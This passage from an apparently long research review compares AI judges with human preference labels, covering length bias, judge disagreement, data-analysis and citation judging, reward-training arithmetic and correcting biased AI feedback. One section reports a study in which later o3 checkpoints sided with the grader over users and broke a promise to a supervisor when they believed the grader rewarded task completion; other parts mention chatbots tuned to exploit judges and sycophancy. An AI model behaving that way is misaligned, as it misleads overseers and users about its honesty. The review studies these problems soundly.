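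This seems to contradict the argument for relative correction, because Arena's voters also like long answers. One explanation is that some developers had tuned their chatbots to AlpacaEval's judge. The biggest falls in rank were among open models trained on preference data, which Dubois and colleagues consider consistent with such tuning. Long answers would then be partly a sign that a chatbot was exploiting the judge, so removing the effect of length would improve the ranking even if people generally liked long answers.

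The two studies also measure agreement at different levels. A ranking depends on each chatbot's average result, so a correction can improve the ranking while making the judge agree less with people on individual pairs. Bridge compares individual labels, which matter more for AI feedback.

As with Arena's style control, removing the effect of length can also remove some real quality. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* separates what a judge rewards into qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, and the amount of information, which does. Its experiments suggest that length influences verdicts through the amount of information. An evaluator who wants to stop chatbots from padding their answers may still prefer the absolute correction, even if it somewhat lowers agreement with voters.

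### Does a judge have one underlying score?

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each answer has one score and that inconsistent choices are random noise around it. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this assumption on seven open models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. Each model compared every pair among 50 items in four tasks: which city has more people, which isotope has the longer half-life, which joke is funnier, and which person a runaway car should sacrifice. The team repeated the comparisons with four prompts and both answer orders.

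Suppose a model prefers A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. If its choices reflect one score per item, plus independent errors of the same size for every item, it must prefer A to C at least 70% of the time, because the score gap between A and C is at least as large as either of the other two gaps. Chawla and colleagues measured how far each model's choices fell short of this minimum. They then compared the shortfall with that in data simulated from a single noisy ordering. The simulation allowed any increasing relationship between an item's advantage and its chance of winning.

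In nearly every case, the models' shortfalls were larger than a single ordering could explain, and the excess remained with the prompt and order fixed. Some models' choices formed cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. The excess varied greatly. For a fixed prompt and order, it was typically about nine percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

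A mixture of consistent orderings can produce such cycles. If a language model follows the orderings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often, it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each two thirds of the time. Chawla and colleagues fitted a statistical model with up to five orderings, which usually predicted unseen pairs at least as well as a single ordering. The gains were largest for the moral dilemmas and half-lives. In the factual tasks, the orderings seem to reflect confusion about particular items. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one.

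The team notes that errors correlated between items could look the same as several orderings. Gemma 4 31B's choices on the moral dilemmas also failed the test for a single ordering, but the mixture model found only one ordering in them.

Cycles don't invalidate Bridge, because for preference pairs it scores each comparison, not each answer. They matter more for reward models, which give each answer a single score and so can't reproduce a cycle. A mixture would also change what Bridge's gaps mean, because opposite preferences within one judge could cancel out, as they can among pooled voters. The study didn't use chatbot answers, and in the most similar task, comparing jokes, the extra orderings improved predictions little or not at all.

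## Tests of 2026 on data analysis, cited answers, fiction and research proposals

When Bridge estimates that a judge gives bold text more credit than people do, the judge might detect bold text more readily or give it more weight, and the estimate doesn't show which. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate perception (which answer a judge rates as having more of a quality) from prioritisation (how much that quality counts towards its verdict). They asked judges about single qualities as well as for an overall choice.

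### A warm email and a direct one

In one prompt from the study, a user wanted to tell a partner company that the user's side would write the first draft of a contract. Twenty-one language models and seven people compared two answers. One was a long, courteous email that gave reasons and proposed a call, and the other made the same points in a few lines.

| Question | Models: long email | Models: short email | People: long email | People: short email |
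|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which is warmer? | 18 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Which is more direct? | 0 | 17 | 0 | 7 |
| Which is more persuasive? | 14 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Which is better overall? | 15 | 6 | 3 | 4 |

Some rows add up to less than 21 or 7 because a few judges gave no clear answer. A model's answer about a single quality counted only if it stayed the same when the team swapped the order of the emails.

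Both groups saw the same differences, but most models chose the long, warm email while most people chose the short, direct one. The people's vote was only four to three, which is weak evidence about people in general. If people preferred the long email as often as the models did (71% of the time), a majority of seven voters would still choose the short one about 11% of the time. The dataset's copy of the long email also breaks off before the end.

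The models did not always prefer the warmer answer. When a user mentioned plans to see *Batman Begins*, five of the six people who chose an answer preferred a friendly reply over a summary of the film, while 12 of the 21 models preferred the summary. When a user greeted the chatbot as Obi-Wan Kenobi, all six people who chose an answer preferred the one that played along, while 12 models preferred the one in which the chatbot explained that it was an AI. Arena's voters also disliked such admissions.

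### How much judges perceive alike

The main study compares 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets on 87 qualities, from humour to factual accuracy. The judges range from very small models to Kimi K3, and none comes from OpenAI or Anthropic. Cao and colleagues left two of the smallest out of the main comparison because those models chose the second answer about 80% of the time. When two of the remaining 19 judges chose different winners, they still agreed on which answer had more of a given quality in 85.9% of comparisons, compared with 91.9% when they chose the same winner. The team calls this "hidden consensus".

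The 85.9% figure leaves out most of the data because it counts a comparison only if each judge gave the same answer in both orders. Among comparisons where the judges disagreed about the winner, 22% met this condition. The overall verdicts were not filtered this way because each judge gave them in only one order. When the team used only the first reading of each quality, judges agreed on 76.5% of the qualities and 76.7% of the winners, so they no longer agreed more on qualities than on winners.

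When judges chose different winners, they agreed 96% of the time about which answer was more verbose, but only 64% of the time about factual accuracy and 66% about whether the final answer was correct. Many disagreements over the winner may therefore come from disagreement about which answer is right.

To measure prioritisation, Cao and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each judge, predicting its verdicts from its own readings of the 87 qualities. Using each judge's own readings avoids the circularity in Li and colleagues' study, where GPT-4-Turbo annotated the answers for every judge.

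The judges' weights differed, with an average correlation of 0.61 between any two judges. In a simulation where all the judges had identical weights, the correlation was 0.94, so estimation error can't explain the difference. The correlation stayed low, at 0.58, when the regressions used the majority's reading of each quality for every judge. When two judges agreed on every quality for which both gave a stable answer, and there were at least 20 such qualities, they still chose different winners 14.5% of the time. Some of that disagreement may be random error in the single overall verdict.

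Differences in perception also matter. The regressions predicted judges' verdicts with 82.2% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 79.9% when the team replaced the judges' weights with another model's, and to 73.9% when it replaced their readings of the answers instead. Cao and colleagues warn that the two replacements differ in size, so the figures don't show which source of disagreement matters more.

### Seven people and 23 chosen cases

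The human part of the study is very small. The seven people rated 23 hand-picked pairs, 21 of which had divided the models. On those 21, people agreed with one another on 57.6% of the overall choices and 92.8% of the ratings of the two or three qualities the team asked about. They chose a winner before rating the qualities, and that choice could have influenced the ratings.

The majority of people agreed with the majority of models on 54 of 55 questions about a quality, but the two majorities preferred the same option in only 13 of the 22 pairs that had a human majority. The second figure may overstate the difference in priorities, because in at least six of those pairs the models split 10 to 11, and one changed vote would have reversed their majority. With a split that even, the two majorities would match only about half the time even if people and models had similar tastes. The results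 show that people can see the same qualities as models and choose differently, but not how often this happens.

### Changing the weights

Cao and colleagues also kept each judge's readings and learned new weights from a dataset's labels. This raised average agreement with the labels from 66.5% to 72.0% on pairs held back for testing, and all 21 judges improved. With 256 labels per dataset, learning new weights worked better than fine-tuning for the four judges on which the team tried both.

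Some of these datasets used AI labels or benchmark answers instead of human judgements. On a large release of Arena votes, the average gain was only about three percentage points, and no judge got above 67.2%. That is close to the 66% at which predictions of HUMAINE's votes levelled off. Fixed weights can correct a judge's average priorities, but they can't make up for errors in the judge's readings or for differences in what voters want.

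The results also make it more likely that reversed labels explain GPT-5.1's 30% agreement with Reddit voters. Before any reweighting, all but the smallest of the 21 judges agreed with Reddit votes on 54% to 62% of pairs, though their pairs came from a wider range of forums than GPT-5.1's.

### Charts and checks in data analyses

A finished piece of work has more qualities to judge than a chat answer. On *DSArena*, users upload their own data and a question, and two AI agents each run an analysis and write a report. The user picks the better report without knowing which models produced the two. In four months, the site collected 2,038 votes on 12 models from 779 users.

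The team gave 500 of these pairs to GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro. Each model disagreed with the human vote on about a third of them, slightly more often than the 2025 judges did on general chat. The table shows how often people and judges chose the analysis with a given advantage, leaving out pairs where neither analysis had that advantage. A tool call is one use of a tool, such as running a piece of code.

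| Advantage of the analysis | People chose it | Average of the three judges |
|---|---|---|
| More figures | 69.7% | 56.7% |
| More pages in the report | 68.9% | 57.6% |
| More tool calls | 60.6% | 67.9% |
| More generated files | 64.9% | 71.7% |
| Shorter running time | 37.4% | 31.1% |

Noisier human votes may be enough to explain the last three rows. In each, people and judges lean the same way, but people's rates are only about 60% to 70% as far from 50% as the judges' rates. Randomly reversing between 16% and 20% of the judges' choices would produce roughly the human figures. Noise can't explain the rows on figures and pages, where people have a stronger preference than the judges.

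However, the human percentages in those two rows don't match the rest of the data. Across all 2,038 votes, the report with more pages won only 50.4% of the time and the one with more figures 57.2%. A random sample of 500 would rarely differ from the full set by more than about five points, and the other three features differ by only two to seven. Perhaps the team counted pages and figures differently, or left more pairs out. If the judges should be compared with the rates for all the votes, the gap on figures disappears and the gap on pages changes direction.

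A regression on all the votes suggests that people preferred more figures, but gives no clear evidence that they preferred greater length. It controlled for which models competed and for eight other features. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of figures multiplied the odds of winning by 1.68. The corresponding estimate for pages was 0.73, which was not clearly different from 1.

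The judges' written explanations stressed validation, consistent numbers and statistical support. In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better charts and the other was more correct. People chose the more correct report in 15 of these pairs, while the judges did so in 25 to 29. The sample is small, and the judges themselves decided which report was more correct. People's 15 out of 37 is also consistent with no overall preference.

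It also doesn't show that users value charts more than correctness. Among the 1,751 votes with a recorded reason, users cited accuracy in 48.5% and better charts in 31.8%. They may care about correctness but miss errors. In one pair, two of the judges praised a report for treating a non-significant result as inconclusive, while the user preferred the other report, which had better charts. Few users without some training in statistics would notice a mistake in interpreting such a result. The study also doesn't describe how the judges viewed the charts, and a judge that couldn't see them clearly would give them little credit.

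The disagreements changed the ranking of the 12 models, unlike those between MultiPref's experts and crowd workers, which cancelled out when models were ranked. The rankings from the judges' verdicts correlated with the human ranking at 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 0.54 for MiMo and 0.46 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Using only 500 votes, about 83 per model, explains some of the shortfall but not most of it. The confidence intervals published for the full ranking suggest that two separate samples of 500 human votes would give ratings with a correlation of about 0.9.

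### What citations add to an answer

Readers can also be impressed by an answer's references without checking them. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) studied how references affect choices between answers to scientific questions. Their main source was SciArena, with 12,249 pairs judged by 102 researchers. They also used the 169 suitable pairs from ResearchQA, judged by annotators who had a PhD or were working towards one. The four model judges (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 30B and Skywork-Critic 70B) date from 2024 and 2025, so they are weaker than DSArena's.

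The team measured the number of citations and their diversity. Diversity is the Shannon entropy of the sources:

diversity = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Each p is the share of an answer's citations that go to one source. An answer that cites four different papers once each has a diversity of 2, and an answer that cites one paper three times and another once has a diversity of 0.81.

Answers with more references usually contain more information, so the regression controlled for length and for how much of an answer's content was missing from its rival. On SciArena, it also controlled for the strength of the chatbots and for effects that vary with the subject and type of question. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when its advantage on a feature is one standard deviation larger.

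| Feature | People, SciArena | Judges, SciArena | People, ResearchQA | Judges, ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation diversity | +1.8 | +5.2 to +7.5 | +11.7 | +7.8 (Llama), +8.8 (Gemma), others unclear |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −2.1 (Llama), −12.8 (Skywork), others unclear | −6.5 | No clear effect |
| Length | No clear effect | Strongly positive for Gemma and Qwen, negligible for Skywork | +21.4 | +5.9 to +11.2, Skywork unclear |

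People liked a range of sources but disliked large numbers of citations. They would prefer four citations to four papers over eight citations to the same four papers, even though the diversity is equal. On SciArena, the judges rewarded diversity more strongly than people did. Noisier human votes could explain that difference, but not why people disliked large numbers of citations more than three of the four judges did.

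The results for length again depend on the dataset. On SciArena, Gemma and Qwen favored longer answers and people didn't, while on ResearchQA people favored them more than any judge did. So Bridge's finding that judges undervalue length doesn't hold for every set of votes. ResearchQA is small, so it can barely detect an effect of six or seven points, and all its answers came from the same two chatbots.

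The annotators could open the cited sources, while the judges saw only the text, which may explain some of the gap. This difference in access doesn't explain one result on ResearchQA, where some answers contained citation numbers with no entry in the reference list, or entries that the text never cited. People penalised such mismatches by 10.1 points, while the judges applied no comparable penalty, even though the mismatches were visible in the text.

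Hou and colleagues then damaged the reference lists in ResearchQA without changing the answers. Shuffling the words in each title, or changing the years, made all four judges less likely to choose the answer with the damaged list, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Wrong years in the past reduced an answer's chances more than years in the future, which are plainly impossible, so the judges may have been reacting to references that looked old. Attaching the wrong web address to each title, which makes a reference useless to a reader who follows the link, reduced them by only 2 to 4 points. The reference lists evidently affected the judges' choices, but these results don't show that the judges assess whether a citation is valid. The team didn't show the damaged lists to people, who might miss the same faults.

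### Readers divided over short stories

A judge of fiction has little to check. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories by reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, with stories by models without this training. It used 20 story ideas in each of three match-ups, for 60 pairs of stories. Seven students of English or psychology chose between the stories on authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional effect and narrative complexity, and then overall.

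The automatic judge combined versions of Llama 3.1, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3.5. For each quality, it used the version that best matched human ratings of older stories. It scored each story separately from 1 to 5, and the story with the higher average counted as its choice.

| Match-up | Readers' votes for the reasoning model | Judge's choices for the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (automatic reasoning) v GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% |
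| GPT-5 (high reasoning) v GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 v DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95.0% |
| All 60 pairs | 55.2% | 98.3% |

None of the three human results clearly differs from an even split. Each is based on 20 pairs, and the study could reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more.

The judge favored the reasoning models in nearly every pair, but its preference was weaker than that suggests. DeepSeek-R1's stories scored only 0.21 points higher than DeepSeek-V3's on average, but because the higher score always wins a pair, a small, steady advantage is enough to win almost all of them. Readers who had the same slight preference but chose less consistently would have split their votes much more evenly. That could explain much of the gap between readers and judge on the GPT pairs, where both lean the same way, but it explains the DeepSeek pairs poorly.

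Agreement between the judge and the readers averages 64.9%, which probably isn't comparable with the 53.9% agreement between two readers. The judge chose the reasoning model in 59 of 60 pairs, so it could match at most 57% of the individual votes on overall preference. The 64.9% therefore probably measures its agreement with the majority of readers. On overall preference in the DeepSeek pairs, the judge and the readers agreed on only six of 20 pairs (30%).

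The seven readers' shares of votes for the reasoning model ranged from 36.7% to 80% over 60 pairs. Chance would rarely produce such a wide range if all seven were equally likely to choose that model. The study attributes much of the disagreement to readers weighting the five qualities differently, based on a regression for each reader. Two readers, for example, relied mainly on engagement and authenticity.

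But the readers hardly agreed about the qualities. Two readers chose the same story as the more empathetic 59% of the time and as the more complex 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In Cao and colleagues' chosen cases, agreement on qualities was 92.8%. Readers can easily see whether an email is direct, but they may differ on how empathetic a story is. A halo effect like the one HUMAINE's ratings suggest would also lower agreement, because the readers liked different stories.

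Sentence length may explain part of the judge's preference. GPT-5's sentences were 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's on average, and the judge gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences. Readers also tended to prefer those stories. But the two DeepSeek models wrote sentences of similar length, and the judge still chose R1 in 19 of 20 pairs.

### Which research idea is better

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) tested how models chose between possible next steps for 19 recent machine-learning papers, in 80 comparisons. When the models' choices differed from those of the papers' authors, the models often favoured scaling a method up or making it more general, and several models shared some of these preferences.

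*TIGER* (2026) tests more directly whether models share a taste that people don't. It trained separate reward models from the same language model, using ratings that two human researchers and three language models gave to research ideas. The table shows how often each reward model predicted which of two ideas a researcher had rated higher.

| Source of the training ratings | Accuracy on researcher 1 | Accuracy on researcher 2 |
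|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| Researcher 2 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Haiku | 54.4% | 45.8% |

One researcher's ratings predicted the other's far better than any language model's ratings did. The models' ratings also predicted one another well, with 76% to 91% accuracy. If the researchers shared the models' taste and differed only by random noise, the models' ratings should have predicted each researcher's ratings at least as well as the other researcher's did. The difference in taste therefore looks systematic, at least between these three models and these two people. The two researchers happen to share interests and can't represent researchers in general.

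Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked more researchers about a narrower subject, AI safety. Their benchmark, TASTE, contains 92 pairs of research proposals labelled by experienced researchers in the field. They built it because automating safety research would require models that can tell good ideas from weak ones, a skill that is hard to check automatically.

To get reliable labels, the team had the researchers discuss their disagreements and revise their scores, and kept only labels in which they reported strong confidence. The team estimates that an experienced researcher would agree with the final labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Discussion may have led researchers to consider points they had missed, but it may also have drawn them towards the view of the more persuasive colleague. When the team presented *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, one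 commenter doubted that either the people or the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

With 92 pairs, the 95% margin of error on a score of 60% is about ten points. Fable 5 is therefore probably worse than the researchers, and its score is barely distinguishable from random guessing. A judge guessing at random would match at least 55 of the 92 labels about 4% of the time, and the best of several such judges would do so more often.

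## Training on model-generated preferences

A chatbot trained on a judge's labels picks up the judge's consistent preferences, and training can make them much stronger. For example, if a judge picks the longer of two answers 80% of the time, the chatbot can end up nearly always writing long ones. The size of the shift depends largely on how heavily developers penalise the chatbot for changing during training.

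### How a reward gap changes a chatbot

Liu and colleagues write the goal of reward training, for each prompt, as maximising:

average reward − τ × (divergence from the starting model)

The divergence is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the chatbot's answers, and τ sets the size of the penalty. At the best trade-off, shifting a little probability from one answer to another brings no net gain. This requires reward − τ × log(new probability / old probability) to be the same for every answer, so:

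new probability = old probability × exp(reward / τ) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and drops out when we compare two answers:

new odds of A over B = old odds × exp((reward of A − reward of B) / τ)

In the example at the start, judge L picked the longer answer in 80 of 100 pairs, while judge R and people each picked it in 50. Under the Bradley-Terry model, L's labels give the longer answer a reward advantage of log(80/20), or about 1.39. With a penalty of 0.5, training on that reward multiplies the odds of a long answer by exp(1.39/0.5), or 16. R's labels and people's labels give neither answer an advantage, so the odds stay the same.

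The next table shows the effect of L's labels on a chatbot that originally wrote long answers half the time.

| Penalty τ | Odds of a long answer multiplied by | Long answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 67% |
| 1 | 4 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 94% |
| 0.25 | 256 | 99.6% |

With a penalty of 1, the chatbot writes long answers exactly as often as L chooses them. With a smaller penalty, it exaggerates L's preference, so even a slight preference can matter. If a judge chooses answers with some feature 53% of the time and people are indifferent to it, a penalty of 0.1 multiplies the odds of that feature by 3.3, raising its share from 50% to 77%. Wedgwood and colleagues' six-point gap on harmful requests was about the size of this judge's preference.

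R's errors do harm training, because random reversals weaken every other lesson. In the earlier example, they cut the more accurate answer's share of wins from 90% to 66%. With a penalty of 0.5, training on people's labels multiplies the odds of an accurate answer by 81, but training on R's multiplies them by only 3.8. More labels from R would not help, since they would only give a more precise estimate of the smaller gap. Lowering the penalty to about 0.15 would restore the full effect on accuracy, but it would also magnify any mistakes in the reward.

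DPO skips the reward model but has the same optimum under the same assumptions. It fits the chatbot's probabilities so that τ times the change in log-odds between two answers matches the log-odds in the labels. Training on L's labels therefore still multiplies the odds by 16.

### What the calculation assumes

The example assumes that each prompt has one long and one short answer that are otherwise equally good, that there are enough labels to measure the gap exactly, and that training reaches the optimum. Training that stops early would change the chatbot less.

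Real chatbots also aren't limited to two lengths. If the reward keeps rising with each extra sentence, a chatbot may learn to write longer answers than any in the preference data. More generally, Liu and colleagues point out that training changes a chatbot's answers, so a reward model that was accurate on the original answers may misjudge the new ones. Training also favours the answers that the reward model overrates.

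Liu and colleagues describe averaging several reward models, so that the chatbot can't exploit the mistakes of just one, and subtracting points where the reward is uncertain. Neither remedy would remove L's preference for length, because reward models trained on L's labels would all share it and nothing would make them uncertain about it.

### Matched chatbots trained on human and AI labels

A direct test is to train the same chatbot twice on the same pairs, once with human labels and once with a model's. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google did this in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) for summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless replies. PaLM 2 Large, then a leading Google model, supplied the AI labels. The team used each set of labels to train a reward model, which they then used to train the smallest PaLM 2 model. Human evaluators compared the results.

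| Comparison | Wins on summaries | Wins on helpful conversation |
|---|---|---|
| AI-trained v starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human-trained v starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI-trained v human-trained | 50% | 52% |

In the test of harmless conversation, evaluators rated each answer separately. They considered 64% of the starting model's answers harmless, compared with 76% after training on human labels and 88% after training on AI labels. The labelling model didn't have to be larger than the model being trained. When the smallest PaLM 2 labelled the summaries, the resulting model still beat the starting model 68% of the time.

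These results show that AI labels can work as well as human ones overall, but not that training on them produces the same behaviour. The two chatbots could tie even if one won votes for its accuracy and the other for its detail. Both wrote longer answers than the starting model, and Lee and colleagues report that both still beat it after a correction for length. The AI labels also had an advantage unrelated to taste, because they were probabilities, such as 60% to 40%, and so carried more information per pair than the human labels, which recorded only a choice.

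A more informative experiment would measure the same features in the labels and in the trained chatbots. If a judge rewarded bold text more than people did, researchers could check whether a chatbot trained on the judge's labels used more bold text than one trained on people's, and whether the difference grew as the penalty fell. Other training experiments have tested parts of this process. Li and colleagues' small chatbots scored higher with a judge after training towards its preferences, and reversing 1,000 of Arena's votes on refusals greatly changed what a reward model learned.

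### Which judges train good chatbots

Developers also need to know which judge to use before they train a model. Frick and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine reward models each picked preferred and rejected answers, and the team used DPO to train a copy of Llama on each reward model's choices. They then put the copies on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 votes.

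The best copy scored 38 points higher than the original Llama, enough to win about 55% of contests between the two. Four of the nine copies scored two to six points below the original, a difference within the margin of error, so training on those reward models' choices had no measurable benefit.

The best predictor of a copy's score was the share of individual human votes that its reward model matched. The reward model's accuracy at ranking whole chatbots barely predicted the score. On difficult prompts, for instance, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B's ranking of chatbots had a correlation of 0.95 with the human ranking, but it matched only 57% of individual votes, and the copy of Llama trained with it didn't improve. Llama-3-OffsetBias's ranking had a correlation of only 0.69, yet its copy gained 22 points. A judge that reproduces a leaderboard may therefore be a poor source of training labels,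 because a chatbot trains on individual pairs.

Agreement with human votes on pairs of answers isn't enough either. On difficult prompts, Frick and colleagues' baseline that rewards only verbosity matched 59.8% of the votes, and OffsetBias matched 59.1%. But on questions with checkable answers, OffsetBias identified the correct answer 64% of the time and the verbosity baseline only 46%, slightly worse than guessing. The team did not train a copy of Llama on the baseline's choices, but such a copy would presumably have learned mainly to write longer answers.

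Accuracy predicted the results best when Frick and colleagues judged each reward model by its weakest categories of prompts, with a correlation of 0.80. They suggest that a chatbot can exploit a weakness in any one area during training. But with only nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.3 to 0.96. The study also trained only on the choices of reward models, so it doesn't show whether the same measures work for language models prompted to act as judges.

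### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

Mixing a small number of human labels into cheap but biased AI labels does not correct the bias. If people supply 20% of the labels and judge L supplies 80%, the longer answer wins in 74% of pairs. Training on these labels with a penalty of 0.5 still multiplies the odds of a long answer by 8. Lee and colleagues also combined human and AI labels and found no improvement over human labels alone.

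Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use the human labels to estimate the AI judge's bias and subtract it. The judge labels a large set of pairs, as well as a smaller set that people have also labelled. Training then minimises:

(loss on the large set) − (loss with AI labels − loss with human labels, both on the small set)

The loss measures how badly the chatbot fits the labels. In the example, L picks the longer answer in 80% of pairs in both sets, and people pick it in 50% of pairs in the small set. The method subtracts this 30-point difference, which leaves no preference for length. If different chatbots wrote the two sets of answers, the method also gives more weight to the human-labelled pairs that most resemble the large set.

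The benefit depends on how often the judge disagrees with people, because the correction is itself an estimate. Suppose a researcher has 100 human labels and wants to estimate how often people prefer the longer answer.

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| 100 human labels alone | ±10 points |
| 10,000 labels from L, corrected with the 100 | ±9 points |
| 10,000 labels from R, corrected with the 100 | ±11 points |
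| 10,000 labels from a judge that reverses only 10% of people's choices, all towards length, corrected with the 100 | ±6 points |

At 70% agreement, which is typical of recent judges on general chat, the correction removes the bias but barely improves on the human labels alone. With R, it makes the estimate worse. This is a simplified case, and a method could avoid this problem by giving the AI labels less weight when they add little information. But Xia and colleagues' error bound for the full method has the same pattern, with a term that grows with the rate of disagreement and shrinks as human labels are added.

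Their experiments used deliberately biased judges. One favoured the first answer, one favoured longer answers, and one favoured text it was likely to write. These judges agreed with the target labels on 63% to 67% of pairs. The corrected methods did better than training on mixed labels and came close to training on target labels alone. However, models also produced the target labels. A sentiment classifier labelled film reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled summaries and conversations. The experiments therefore show that these methods can correct one model's labels towards another's, but they did not test the methods on the noise and disagreement in real human votes.

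Another approach is to decide which pairs most need a human label. In *Hybrid Preferences* (2025), Miranda and colleagues used MultiPref's human and AI labels to train a model that predicts how well a reward model would perform if trained on a given mixture of the two. They then chose the mixture with the best predicted performance. That mixture produced more accurate reward models than human or AI labels alone, and human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. The study measured these gains on reward model benchmarks, and a chatbot trained with the mixture might not improve as much.

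In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) send cases in the opposite direction, from a reward model trained on human preferences to a strong model judge. The reward model needs less compute, so it scores most answers, and the judge scores those where the reward model is uncertain. This makes sense if the reward model's main problem is unfamiliar answers, on which strong judges do better. It would not catch a consistent bias, because a reward model can be confident when it is wrong.

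### Learning what the grader wants

Besides learning a fixed taste, such as a liking for long answers, a model could learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, even when it knows that users want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training.

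When the grader rewards what users prefer, a model trying to please its grader behaves the same as one trying to help its users. Stating a conflict between the two in the prompt might reveal the test. The team therefore fine-tuned copies of each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one set, the grader rewarded single quotation marks in code while users preferred double ones, and in the other, the preferences were reversed. If a model follows the grader, the two copies should use different quotation marks.

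The team also used two other neutral coding habits, and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European Union law. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more strongly in all three comparisons. Results changed much less in comparisons without the grader, so the later versions were probably not just more responsive to the documents.

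In another test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

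In each case, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. Changing the model's belief about the grader multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 early in training and by about 68 late. The late version was therefore very honest when it believed honesty earned a reward, so an ordinary honesty test could have been misleading.

This evidence comes from a single training run, and the trend was weaker or unclear on two of the four main coding tests. Fine-tuning on invented documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. The documents described an automated grader of code, not a judge of chat answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about AI feedback. A chatbot could also learn to score well with a reward model built from human votes, but the preferences of one model judge are probably easier to learn than those of thousands of voters,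 because they stay the same from pair to pair.

If this happens with AI feedback, comparing preferences feature by feature would miss part of the risk. A judge might weigh every feature as people do and still train a chatbot whose good behaviour depends on what it believes the judge rewards.

### Are human labels noisy but unbiased?

People often describe human labels as noisy but unbiased and AI labels as consistent but biased. If that were right, a model trained on enough human labels would eventually learn the right preferences, but no number of AI labels would be enough.

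The claim about AI labels is roughly true, although position bias also adds noise to them when developers shuffle the order of the answers.

The claim about human labels is harder to defend. Votes are unbiased by definition if the aim is to learn what those voters choose, but they can be biased as a measure of accuracy, of what helps users in the long run, or of what a wider population wants. Arena's users, for example, tended to prefer answers that agreed with their invalid moral claims. HUMAINE's participants slightly favoured sycophancy, with an odds ratio of 1.12. If a reward model learned that preference exactly, training with a penalty of 0.1 would multiply the odds of an answer one standard deviation more sycophantic by about 3. Collecting more votes from the same people would measure the bias more precisely but would not remove it.

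In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model flattered its users. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A trial with a small group of users had gone well, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI therefore relied too much on users' approval, both in training the model and in deciding to release the update.

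Sycophancy also has sources other than human votes. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured it at each stage of training in three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. They tested whether a model abandoned a correct answer when challenged, echoed a user's opinions, or protected a user's self-image when giving advice. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, but before preference training, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. The preference stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

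Yang and colleagues conclude that developers should also look for sycophancy in their earlier training data. Their result shows that preference training need not add much sycophancy, but it doesn't rule out that human votes encourage it, because the labels in Tülu 3's preference training came largely from a language model. OpenAI describes a case in which a particular human signal apparently did increase sycophancy. Both cases fit Bhattacharjee and colleagues' finding that the reward for agreement varies with the claim and the setting.

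### What human labels are for

Whether a judge's disagreement with people counts as a mistake depends on why developers wanted human labels. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible roles for those labels.

On the *extension* view, annotators apply the developers' judgement to cases that the developers have no time to decide. If an annotator disagrees with the developers, the annotator is wrong, and the developers can overrule the label. On the *evidence* view, annotators supply information about something independent of the developers. This may be a fact, such as whether an answer is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether most people would find the answer offensive. On the *authority* view, annotators have some right to decide how the chatbot should behave because they represent the wider population. Developers then have a reason to follow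 the annotators' decision even if they disagree with it and the annotators have no special expertise.

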